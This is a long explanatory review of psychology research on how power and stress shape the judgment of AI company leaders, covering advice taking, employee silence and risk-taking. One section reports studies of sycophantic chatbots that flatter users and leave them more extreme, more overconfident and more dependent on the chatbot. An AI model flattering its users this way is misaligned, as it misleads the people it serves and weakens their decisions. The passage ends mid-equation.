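# How concentrated power and crisis stress affect the judgment of frontier AI leaders

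## Who makes the decisions, and how power and stress are studied

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At each company, a founder or chief executive, usually with a few senior colleagues, decides whether to start a large training run, when to release the finished model and whether to halt work that looks dangerous, though voting shares and boards limit that authority to differing degrees. These decisions are rare, and a rival's launch or a security incident can leave only days to make them. Some are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the company cannot recall the copies. Psychologists have long studied how power and severe stress affect judgment, but largely as separate subjects, while the head of an AI company may have to make decisions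 with great power and under great stress.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that these decisions will get harder. If AI takes over much of research, decades of technological change could arrive within years, and people who think no faster than before would face hard-to-reverse choices in rapid succession. The paper therefore recommends raising the chance that those with most power over the technology, including company chief executives and politicians, are "responsible, competent, and accountable". Its example of the danger is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is one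 participant's recollection, and it doesn't show exactly what goes wrong when powerful people have to hurry. Experiments can test parts of that question separately, but their results depend heavily on how the experimenters defined and produced power and stress.

### Power, sense of power and status

Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people care about. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, give the example of a manager who picks the staff for a high-profile project. She has power only over the employees who want to be on it, and less power over those who could get the same thing elsewhere. For the same reason, a researcher with several job offers is hard to command. Many older definitions equate power with influence, the ability to change what others do. Magee and Galinsky leave influence out because otherwise powerful people would get their way by definition,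 and nobody could study the cases in which they don't.

A person's sense of power can differ from the power they actually hold. The psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues defined it in 2012 as "a perception of one's capacity to influence others" and wrote a questionnaire to measure it. *It's All About Power*, which presents a German version of that eight-item scale, gives the example of an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without any formal position. Conversely, an executive may control thousands of jobs and still feel at the mercy of investors and rivals. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) divides the feeling into perceived control over other people and perceived freedom from their unwanted influence. That executive would score high on control and low on freedom.

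Status is the respect that other people grant. A scientist whose judgment the whole field admires, but who controls no budget and hires nobody, has status but little power. Magee and Galinsky point out that status and power tend to reinforce each other, since people give resources to those they respect, and control over resources can earn respect. When people have power but aren't respected, observers tend to see them as undeserving and judge them harshly.

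### How researchers create power

The simplest method is to ask people to remember having power. In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) asked one group of students to write about a time when they had controlled whether someone else got something that person wanted, or had been in a position to evaluate that person. To reinforce the feeling of power, these students then divided some lottery tickets between themselves and another student. A second group wrote about a time when someone had such power over them. Each student then went alone into a room where a fan blew annoyingly at the only seat, and nothing indicated whether they were allowed to touch it. In the group that had recalled having power, 69% moved the fan or switched it off, compared with 42% of the others. The method became very popular, but researchers have since come to doubt that remembering power is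 a good substitute for holding a position of power.

A second method is to assign people a role. In another experiment, Galinsky and colleagues had 32 people fill in a leadership questionnaire, then told one person in each small group that his or her answers showed the most suitability for the role of manager. The experimenters had actually assigned the roles at random. The manager was to direct the others in building a Lego model, evaluate them in private and divide a $15 bonus, while the builders could not evaluate the manager. Before the building began, everyone played one hand of computer blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer's 10. Ninety-two per cent of the managers took another card, compared with 58% of the builders and 59% of a further 17 people who had no role. The similar rates in the last two groups suggest that having power made people more likely to act, rather than that lacking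 it made them less likely to. Taking a card is the better play with that hand, so the result does not show that the managers were reckless. If one more manager had declined a card, the difference between managers and builders would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

The third method gives participants real control over other people's pay, often combined with a role, as with the $15 bonus. The review *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes experiments in which managers earned a fixed sum while their subordinates' earnings depended on the managers' ratings. Experimenters can also vary how much power participants have. Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret told some participants that their opinions of internship applicants would count for 30% of the final decision, and others that their opinions would not count at all.

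Each method has a weakness. People given a manager's role may act decisively because they think managers should, or because planning the task has used up their attention. Galinsky and colleagues raised both objections to their own blackjack study, and then avoided them by asking people to recall a time they had power. But remembering power doesn't give participants actual control over anyone.

Outside the laboratory, researchers compare managers with subordinates in real organisations or ask employees to fill in sense-of-power scales. These studies are more realistic than experiments but lack random assignment, which is a serious weakness because people who gain power may already differ from those who don't. Guinote reports that the trait that best predicts who rises is dominance, the drive to gain power over others through assertive and confident behaviour. A survey that finds bosses more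 confident than their staff may therefore reflect who gets promoted rather than how promotion changes people.

### How researchers create stress

Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, and it lasts minutes to hours. Defending a decision before a hostile panel would cause it in most people. Chronic stress is strain that lasts weeks or years, such as that of someone caring for a seriously ill relative. Vandenabeele, Joosen and van Dam (2025), in *Chronic stress in relation to clinical burnout*, examined 45 reviews and found no two with exactly the same definition of chronic stress. Some reviews defined it as lasting exposure to pressure, and others as the body's lasting reaction to that pressure. An executive who spends a year fighting lawsuits is chronically stressed under the first definition, but under the second only if her body has reacted.

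Nobody can ethically put volunteers through a year of strain, so the experiments deal almost entirely with acute stress. The standard procedure is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, set it out step by step:

1. The participant has three minutes to prepare a case for being given his or her dream job.
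2. The participant then speaks for five minutes before two or three people in white coats, who give no sign of approval or disapproval, while a camera records.
3. For another five minutes the participant counts backwards aloud in awkward steps, for instance from 2023 in seventeens.

The test raises cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in about 70–80% of people, to two or three times the level found in unstressed comparison groups. Much of the stress comes from being judged. In one control version, participants stand up, talk about a film or a holiday and do easy sums without a panel or camera, and almost none show a stress response. Another version tests groups of up to six, so researchers can study people who are under stress together.

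Alternatively, researchers can induce stress with ice water. In the basic version, described in the review *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, participants hold a hand in water at 0–3 °C for one to three minutes, while a comparison group uses warm water. Many laboratories now add an audience. In the memory experiment *Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding*, participants kept an arm in water at about 3 °C for three minutes, without being told how much time was left, while an impassive experimenter in a lab coat watched and a camera filmed their faces.

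In any stress study, it matters whether the experimenters measured hormones or feelings, because the two often don't match. *Coping with Stress in Athletes*, a review of stress measures, reports that only about a quarter of studies using the Trier test found a significant correlation between cortisol and self-reported stress. A leader may therefore feel calm in a crisis while their cortisol is high, or feel stressed while it is low.

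### The trust game and effect size

Researchers usually measure trust by having people play a game for money. In the trust game, one player, the sender, receives a sum and may pass any part of it to a second player, the receiver. The experimenter multiplies the amount passed, typically by three, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender has $10 and passes $6, the receiver gets $18. If she returns $9, the sender finishes with $13 (the $4 kept plus $9) and she finishes with $9, so both have gained. If she returns nothing, the sender has $4 and she has $18. A sender who trusts nobody keeps the $10. When the amount passed is tripled, the sender comes out ahead only if the receiver returns more than a third of what she gets.

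Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness. The amount sent can overstate trust, because people who like gambling or want the other player to have some money will also send a lot. A careful study has to separate those motives from trust.

Comparing results across such different tasks takes a common unit, and the usual one is the effect size d:

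d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. Suppose senders in a trust game pass on $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.50. Then d is 0.2 if stressed senders pass on 50 cents less, and 0.7 if they pass on $1.75 less. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group will outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 69% when d is 0.7, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. An effect of 0.2 is therefore too small to see in any one person, though it can add up over many people or decisions. An effect of 0.7 is noticeable but still has many exceptions.

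By contrast, when Galinsky and colleagues asked their Lego managers and builders how much power they had, the answers differed by a d of nearly 4. Putting people in charge easily makes them report having power, but changing how they behave afterwards is much harder, and only the effects on behaviour matter for judging a leader.

### Two theories of what power does

Most of the research since 2003 starts from the approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that year. It builds on an older idea in psychology that one motivational system, the approach system, drives people towards possible rewards, while another interrupts what they are doing when punishment threatens. According to the theory, powerful people have more rewards around them and fewer people above them who can punish them, so their approach system is more active. They notice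 opportunities, feel good, think quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. Powerless people live with threat and constraint, which makes them vigilant, careful and slow to act. Keltner and colleagues expected the effect to weaken when the powerful have to answer to somebody or when their position is insecure.

Guinote also uses the approach system to explain the effects of power, but in her account power intensifies the pursuit of whatever goal is foremost in a person's mind, which can be pleasure but usually isn't. Power gives the person energy, strengthens their desire for the goal and prompts them to act. The goals of powerful people come mostly from their roles and settled inclinations. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries to list their goals, growth of the business consistently came first.

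Both theories hold that power makes people act, and the fan and blackjack results fit both. The theories disagree about what powerful people pursue. Priyanka Joshi and Nathanael Fast found that powerful people were more willing than others to give up a small immediate payment for a larger later one. This fits Guinote's theory better than the idea that power increases the appetite for reward, which predicts that powerful people would take the immediate payment. Guinote also cites an experiment in which monkeys formed hierarchies and could then give themselves cocaine, and the subordinate monkeys took more than the dominant ones.

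Keltner and colleagues also disagree with Guinote about how carefully powerful people think and how consistently they behave. Keltner and colleagues expected the powerful to rely on mental shortcuts in general and to follow their own character, behaving much the same from one setting to the next. Guinote expects their effort to vary with the task and their conduct with the situation. In one of her experiments, participants described either a working day or a day of leisure, then read information about both work and social life. Those with power paid closer attention to the information that matched the day they had described. Other researchers found that powerful people rely less on mental shortcuts when a task is important, and think ahead only when it will help with what comes next.

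Suppose a safety team asks its chief executive for two more weeks of testing before a launch. According to the approach-inhibition theory, power draws her towards the gains from launching and away from the warning. According to Guinote's theory, the effect of power depends on her goal. If she wants to meet the launch date, she sees the request as an obstacle and is likely to underrate whatever else could go wrong. Mario Weick and Guinote found that students given power over others were more prone to underestimate how long their coursework would take, because they focused on finishing it and ignored what might get in the way. If she wants a model that passes its safety tests, power would make her push harder for the two weeks.

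That flexibility makes Guinote's account more believable but harder to test, because one can explain almost any decision afterwards by assuming that the person's main goal at the time favored it. The account can be tested only if someone sets or records the goal before the decision, which is easy in a reading experiment and much harder in a company.

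## Why powerful people hear and use less disagreement

A good objection can fail to change a leader's decision because the leader gives it too little weight, or because the people who see the problem never say so plainly. Researchers have measured the first cause more precisely, since they can easily give powerful and powerless people the same advice and see who uses it. The second is harder to observe, but it may matter just as much in a company where staff depend on the leader for pay, promotion and computing power.

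### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, participants estimate a quantity, such as the value of the coins in a jar. They then see somebody else's estimate and may revise their own. From the three numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that a participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

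A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a chief executive thinks a safety fix will take 100 days, an engineer says 160, and the work actually takes 140. If the chief executive gives the engineer's estimate a weight of 0.5, her final estimate is 130 days, 10 days too low. With a weight of 0.2, it is 112 days, 28 days too low.

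Averaging the two estimates works well here because hers is too low and the engineer's is too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the engineer had said 120 days, both estimates would have been too low, and their average of 110 would have been off by 30 days, midway between her error of 40 and the engineer's error of 20. The error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the two estimates. Giving the adviser's estimate a weight far below 0.5 makes sense if the adviser knows much less than the person deciding, but people often judge that poorly.

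Most people give advice too little weight even when nobody has made them feel powerful. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in photographs and then showed them an unnamed adviser's figures, which they gave an average weight of 0.24. People do listen more to someone who seems to know the subject. In another of the paper's experiments, they gave the advice a weight of 0.51 when the experimenters described the adviser as trained, and 0.20 when they described the adviser as untrained.

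### Power, confidence and accuracy

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power makes people discount advice even more. Their first study, outside the laboratory, surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still worked full-time. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgment and their power at work, including their say over salaries, hiring and firing. About four co-workers per participant then rated how much that person reconsidered decisions and took account of colleagues' opinions.

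People who reported more power got slightly lower ratings from co-workers for taking advice, but only after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had worked with the person and whether they thought the person was a good leader. The unadjusted correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. The participants were also far from the top of a company. They were 28 years old on average and supervised seven people. See and colleagues left out ratings from those subordinates, over whom the participants had the most obvious power.

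In the survey, co-workers who thought someone was a good leader also tended to say that he or she took advice, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of that is probably general liking, which raises every rating a person gets, but the result doesn't support the worry that listening to advice makes a leader look weak to colleagues.

See and colleagues next measured actual advice taking. They asked 63 students to estimate the tuition fees of seven American universities, then showed them answers said to come from a fellow student. These were the correct fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Students who scored higher on a sense-of-power questionnaire were more confident in their first estimates and gave the advice less weight (a correlation of −0.33). Their mood did not explain the difference. But confident people may see themselves as powerful because they are confident, so the questionnaire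 results do not establish that feeling powerful made the students more confident.

See and colleagues had 254 adults estimate the value of the coins in three jars, then randomly assigned each person to write about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or their recent meals. The three groups' estimates had been about equally accurate.

| What people wrote about | Weight of advice | Confidence in first estimates (1–7) |
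|---|---|---|
| Having power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
| Their recent meals | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Lacking power | 0.28 | 3.90 |

The people who wrote about meals behaved much like those who wrote about lacking power. This suggests that having power made people less open to advice, rather than that lacking power made them more open. The difference between the powerful and powerless groups was about d = 0.45. For the chief executive in the example, a difference of that size would mean a final estimate of about 111 days instead of about 117, which is a modest loss on one decision.

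In the coin experiment the advice was always right, so anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse. In the final experiment, See and colleagues had 126 students estimate tuition fees and showed each one the answers of a randomly chosen earlier student, which could be good or bad. Students who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it. The first group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the second group's by $8,748.

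See and colleagues conclude that power made people less accurate, but the evidence is weaker than their summary implies. The difference between $10,015 and $8,748 was not statistically significant (p = 0.086, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). Comparing each student's result with what he or she would have achieved by always averaging the student's and adviser's estimates gave firmer evidence. Students in the powerful group did $1,542 worse than that, and students in the powerless group did $498 worse (p = 0.013), so both groups underused good advice, the powerful group more so.

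The powerful group also overestimated its accuracy more. Its members overstated how many of the seven fees they had estimated to within $2,000 by an average of 2.8, compared with 2.1 in the other group. Everyone became more confident after seeing the advice, including people who had hardly used it. A leader may therefore feel better informed after a consultation that hasn't changed her mind about anything.

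See and colleagues also explain the effect mainly by confidence. In all four studies, people with more power were more confident, and more confident people took less advice. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, the link between power and advice taking shrank, and in three of the four studies it was no longer significant. These results fit the idea that power makes people more confident and that confidence makes them take less advice, but they don't prove it. The experimenters randomly assigned power but not confidence, so something else could have changed both confidence and advice taking.

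The results fit poorly with Guinote's theory that power strengthens whatever goal a person has. If the theory is right, power should make someone who wants the right answer focus more on any information that helps. See and colleagues considered this possibility beforehand and predicted the opposite. In the tuition experiment, they offered about half the students a chance to win a $50 gift card if they were among the ten most accurate, but this made no noticeable difference. A defender of Guinote could reply that people who already feel sure of an answer do not see advice as help. If so, wanting to be right would make a leader use advice only if she also suspected she might be wrong.

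In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), Nathanael Fast and colleagues found across five experiments that people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions that lost them money. The effect disappeared when the experimenters made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they held power, which suggests that a high position causes overconfidence through the feeling of power that comes with it. If so, a chief executive is most at risk in the areas where she feels most able. For the founder of an AI company, those could well include the technical and strategic judgments that matter most.

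### Do powerful people ignore experts?

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* that people who feel powerful ignore experts as readily as they ignore beginners. This is much more worrying than ignoring only poor advisers, which would do little harm.

In one experiment, 132 students estimated the value of coins in jars and earned a dollar for each estimate within 25 cents of the truth. They then wrote about having or lacking power and saw an adviser's estimates. Some learned that the adviser had practised the task ten times with feedback. Students who had written about lacking power completely ignored this practised adviser in 9% of their judgments, compared with 76% for those who had written about having power. In another experiment, the expert adviser was among the top 5% of earlier participants at guessing people's weight from photographs.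 The powerless group ignored the expert 7% of the time and the powerful group 56%.

Tost and colleagues think powerful people discount expert advice because they see experts as rivals. An expert has something the leader lacks, so taking the expert's advice means admitting some dependence. People in the powerful group reported feeling more competitive than the powerless group when their adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average. In the last experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power, then learned that they would either compete or cooperate with the adviser later. Those expecting to compete ignored experts in 39% of judgments, compared with 15% for those expecting to cooperate. If rivalry is the cause, a company could make its leader more receptive by having experts work on a shared problem with her instead of presenting them as judges of her plan.

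There is a serious reason for caution about these results. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard put Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, on leave and requested the retraction of four of her articles over concerns about data tampering. It revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing and has sued Harvard. The four articles did not include the 2012 paper or a later one about powerful team leaders that she wrote with Tost and Larrick.

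Six researchers who had published with Gino then set up Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in her other work. They wrote to 143 co-authors on 138 papers and asked, study by study, whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data. According to the answers, which the site publishes without checking, she was involved in all four experiments in the 2012 paper and all three studies in the paper on team leaders. Collecting data is ordinary work for a researcher and is not evidence of tampering, but her involvement means that neither paper contains a study whose data came from her co-authors alone.

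The size of the effects is another reason for caution. See and colleagues, who did not include Gino, used nearly the same procedure in their coin experiment and found weights of 0.19 for the powerful group and 0.28 for the powerless group. Tost and colleagues found weights of 0.14 and 0.63 in theirs, a difference about three times as large when measured in standard deviations. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since one team tested adults online and the other tested students who earned money for accuracy. Still, the smaller effect is the safer estimate. The claim that powerful people give experts' advice no more weight than beginners' advice needs replication by a team that collects its own data.

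### Power as responsibility

Some powerful people are more open to advice than others, and this may depend partly on how they think about their position. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity...*, compared leaders who see power mainly as a chance to get things done with leaders who see it mainly as a duty. For example, a leader with the final say over a launch could see that power as freedom to decide or as an obligation to decide well.

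De Wit and colleagues first surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel, and asked the supervisors' subordinates how well their bosses took advice. This fills a gap left by See and colleagues, who excluded subordinates. Supervisors who felt more powerful took less advice if they saw their power as an opportunity, but feeling powerful made no difference among those who saw it as a responsibility. With so few supervisors and so many statistical adjustments, this pattern could easily be due to chance, so the researchers then ran two experiments.

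The more useful study for judging real leaders involved 217 people in positions of power in Chile and the Netherlands, who typically had about 14 people under them. They estimated the prices of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an American business degree. Some then described a time when power at work had felt like a responsibility, some a time when it had felt like an opportunity, and others their last working day. Finally, they saw estimates from supposed experts, such as a travel company employee for the holiday. Those who had written about responsibility gave the experts more weight than those who had written about opportunity (d = 0.43). The difference between the responsibility group and those who had described a working day was smaller and not statistically significant (d = 0.28, p = 0.088).

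The other experiment gave 75 participants, mostly young women, the role of team captain, with the final say over the team's answers and how to split a €25 bonus. The experimenters described the role to some as a responsibility and to others as an opportunity. Captains who heard it described as a responsibility took more advice (d = 0.66), although the adviser was only a teammate with no special knowledge. They felt as powerful and confident as the other captains, but they thought the advice was more valuable.

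This complicates See and colleagues' explanation, because if captains can become more open to advice without becoming less confident, confidence is only one of the things that keep people from listening. The result also suggests an easier remedy, since telling a chief executive that her advisers have something to offer is less likely to offend her than trying to make her less confident. But the experiments lasted minutes and used reminders that participants had just read or written. They don't show that a leader who often speaks of responsibility takes more advice a year later, or that she is more likely to accept advice to give up something she badly wants.

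Kim and May add another qualification, using a scale that separates power over other people from freedom from their influence. They asked 202 Americans to imagine buying photo software and rate how likely they were to consult other buyers' reviews and how useful and relevant the reviews would be. People who felt they had more control over others were less interested in the reviews, while those who felt freer from others' influence were more interested. Perhaps people who feel free can ask for an opinion without worrying about having to follow it.

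Kim and May also point out that the usual writing task mixes the two kinds of power, because people in the powerful group recall controlling someone else, while people in the powerless group recall someone controlling them. If the pattern held for executives, the worst listener would be someone who commands a large staff but feels constrained by investors and rivals. Applying the findings to executives is a stretch, though, because the survey was about an imaginary purchase, both effects were small, and people who want to read reviews may not change their minds after reading them.

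### What advisers keep to themselves

In all these advice experiments, the adviser's estimate reached the leader unaltered, but people who work for a leader may adjust their estimates first. Suppose the engineer still believes that the safety fix will take 160 days, but says 110 because she has heard the chief executive say 100. Even if the chief executive gives this advice a weight of 0.5, her final estimate is only 105 days, which is 35 days off. By the usual measure the chief executive has listened well, yet she ends up further from the truth than if she had given the honest estimate a weight of only 0.2. If the engineer simply agrees with her, being open to advice can't improve the chief executive's estimate, and the weight of advice can't be calculated because the formula would divide by zero.

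Staff often have reasons not to raise concerns with their bosses. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and most could recall keeping quiet with a boss about something that worried them. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Employees can have such fears even when the boss isn't vindictive, because they have to guess how the boss will react, and a wrong guess can hurt them more than silence would.

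A leader can also silence people just by talking. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) put 106 students into 20 teams for a computer simulation of an expedition up Mount Everest. Each member had some information about the weather, supplies or the climbers' health, and the teams had to share it to decide when to climb and how to divide the oxygen. The day before, some of the leaders wrote about a time when they had power and how that experience could help them lead. The other leaders did no such exercise.

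According to their teammates, leaders who had written about power did 33% of the talking, compared with 19% for the other leaders. Since most teams had five members, 19% is close to an equal share. Teammates also found these leaders less open to ideas, and their teams reached 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams. The leaders may have missed suggestions they needed because teammates had no chance to make them, not because the leaders rejected them.

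Tost and colleagues argue that leaders can dominate a discussion only if the others let them, and that the others do so when the leader has an official position. They tested this with 48 teams of three solving a fictional murder. All three members had the same 45 clues, but another eight were divided among them, and the team was unlikely to identify the killer without pooling those eight. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports that people who felt powerful became more domineering, but they made the discussion less open only when they were the official leader. In another study, telling leaders that every member had something unique to contribute made them more receptive, and their teams did better.

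Gino was involved in collecting the data for these team studies, and the Everest result rests on just 20 teams. The problem does not depend on these studies, though. When one person knows something the others don't, the group can use it only if that person speaks, and nobody else can speak while the leader is talking. At a frontier AI company, the person who ran a worrying test may be several levels below the person who decides on the launch.

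Some staff go further than staying silent and tell the leader that she is right. For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed chief executives, other senior managers and directors at American companies. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgment and leadership. They were also less likely to change strategy when the company performed badly, and eventually more likely to lose their jobs.

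Surveys cannot show whether the flattery or the conceit came first, because conceited executives may attract flatterers or drive out everyone else. But executives are much closer to the heads of AI companies than students guessing at coins are, and the survey results fit what See and colleagues found about confidence. It is plausible that flattery raises a leader's confidence, that she then gives less weight to advice, and that advisers whose objections are ignored have less reason to raise the next one. This is an inference, since none of the studies followed a leader through the whole cycle.

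### AI models as advisers

Leaders who consult a chatbot may also hear too little disagreement, even though it has no salary or promotion to protect. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. As a result, chatbots tend to flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, describes tests in which more than 3,000 people discussed political questions such as gun control with chatbots. The researchers instructed some chatbots to agree with users and others to challenge them. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more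 and tended to regard them as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount the agreement.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An executive in a dispute with her board or her safety team could get the same encouragement at any hour, without anyone else in the company knowing.

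Both research groups recruited members of the general public, not executives. Their experiments used models that are more than a year old, so the results are better evidence of how flattery affects people than of how much today's models flatter.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with one another, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who talked to peers. The researchers did not vary how agreeable ChatGPT was, so flattery may not be the cause. The executives may have trusted its detailed answers too much,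 or those who talked to peers may have grown more cautious because they had to defend bold forecasts to colleagues.

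## Power and risk-taking

Some psychologists think power encourages risk-taking because it draws people's attention to what they could gain. This makes them more optimistic and gives them a stronger feeling of control, so the same risk looks smaller. Suppose a chief executive would delay a launch if she thought a new model had a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If power leads her to put the chance at 2%, she may go ahead even though her tolerance for risk has not changed.

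### Optimism and the feeling of control

In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) ran five studies to test whether power makes people more optimistic about risks and therefore more willing to take them. In the first two, people who generally felt powerful, and people put in a powerful frame of mind by the researchers, judged risks more optimistically than others did. In the third, the researchers brought power to mind without participants noticing, which changed how much risk they preferred in choices about both gains and losses. In the fourth, people in a powerful frame of mind said they were more willing to have unprotected sex. In the fifth, people with a higher sense of power revealed more of their interests in a face-to-face negotiation, which can help both sides reach a deal but also lets the other side exploit them.

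Optimism about the risks, not people's belief in their own abilities, accounted for the link between power and risk-taking. See and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the neglect of advice mainly to people's confidence in their own judgment. Power had less effect on people who felt responsible, much as De Wit and colleagues later found for advice. The participants were students, although a press release on Newswise extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives.

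In an experiment reported in *Illusory Control* (2009), Nathanael Fast and colleagues offered people money for correctly predicting the roll of a die and let them choose who would roll it. Everyone who had just recalled having power chose to roll it themselves, compared with fewer than 70% of the others. Fast and colleagues took this as a sign that power makes people feel in control of things they cannot influence.

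But people who have just recalled being in charge may simply prefer to act, like those who switched off the annoying fan. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) also re-examined the older claim that choosing for oneself, for example between lottery tickets, creates an illusion of control, and found little evidence for it. This is another reason not to assume that people who want to roll the die believe that rolling it helps.

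*Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, a review of two decades of research, adds that power makes failure feel less painful as well as less likely. If so, accurate figures about a risk would solve only part of the problem, because a leader might believe them and still worry too little about the risk.

### When risks cost money

Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) raise the most serious doubts in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*. They suspected that people who write about having power guess that the researcher expects boldness, and act accordingly. To test this, they ran an online experiment with a final sample of 1,633 people. About half wrote about either having or lacking power. Of the rest, some divided five lottery tickets among five other people, which gave them real but very limited power, while the others only watched.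 In an earlier trial, both methods had made people feel much more powerful (d = 1.29 for writing and 1.73 for dividing tickets).

Khademi and colleagues then measured risk-taking in three ways. Participants inflated ten virtual balloons, earning a point for each pump but losing a balloon's points if it burst. They also rated their willingness to take risks. Finally, they chose repeatedly between a 50% chance of $7 and a guaranteed sum that rose from nothing to $4.75. People who held out for a larger guaranteed sum were taking more risk.

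| Measure | Average without power | Difference with power | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (1–7) | 4.28 | +0.17 | 0.04 |
| Pumps per balloon | 18.63 | +0.27 | 0.65 |
| Guaranteed sum that replaced the gamble | $2.64 | +$0.01 | 0.87 |

In one study, power made people describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks (about d = 0.1), but it had no detectable effect on the risks they took in two paid tasks where they could lose money. The study was large enough that an effect above about d = 0.12 is unlikely on either task.

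When Khademi and colleagues asked people to pick the study's hypothesis from a list, 39% of those who had written about power chose correctly, compared with 20% of those in the lottery-ticket groups. But the effect of power did not differ significantly between the writing and lottery-ticket methods, so it isn't clear that people rated themselves higher to fit the hypothesis. The stakes were also only a few dollars, and handing out lottery tickets is very different from running a company. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a brief feeling of power makes people gamble, but much weaker evidence against the same effect from years in charge.

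Summaries of the whole literature are more favourable to the theory. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less restrained behaviour, and these links were stronger than the link between power and reduced caution. Power affected behaviour mostly through people's emotions. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey says that power, like caffeine, strengthens tendencies people already have. If he is right, a leader's conduct before she had much power is a better guide to her later behaviour than the average result of an experiment.

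*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 154 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 (a d of about 0.4) between power and reward-seeking behaviour. That category included speaking up, innovating, competing and cheating as well as risk-taking, so the correlation is not an estimate for risk-taking alone.

Another problem is that many studies of power have no neutral comparison group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared powerful people only with powerless people. These studies cannot show whether power makes people bold or powerlessness makes them timid, and only the first would be a reason to worry about a chief executive.

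### Executives who keep their stock options too long

Economists cannot randomly assign people to run large companies, so they look for signs of overconfidence in what chief executives do with their own money. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) uses stock options, which give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Executives cannot sell these options, and their jobs and reputations depend on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore buy the shares once their market price has risen far enough, sell them and invest the money elsewhere. One who keeps waiting probably expects the price to keep rising under her leadership.

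Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994 and identified overconfident chief executives in three ways. The simplest was to find those who had kept an option until its last year, as 85 of 661 did. The median option kept that long gave the right to buy shares at less than a third of their market price. The second was to find those who at least twice had used none of a set of options by the fifth year, even though the shares had risen more than 67% above the option price. The third was to find those who regularly bought more of their own company's shares.

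A short model shows why overconfidence should affect investment. Let R(I) be the true return on an investment of size I, and suppose a chief executive overestimates that return by a fraction Δ. With no interest to pay, a realistic executive invests until one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar. An overconfident executive who has enough cash goes further, until

(1 + Δ) × R′(I) = 1

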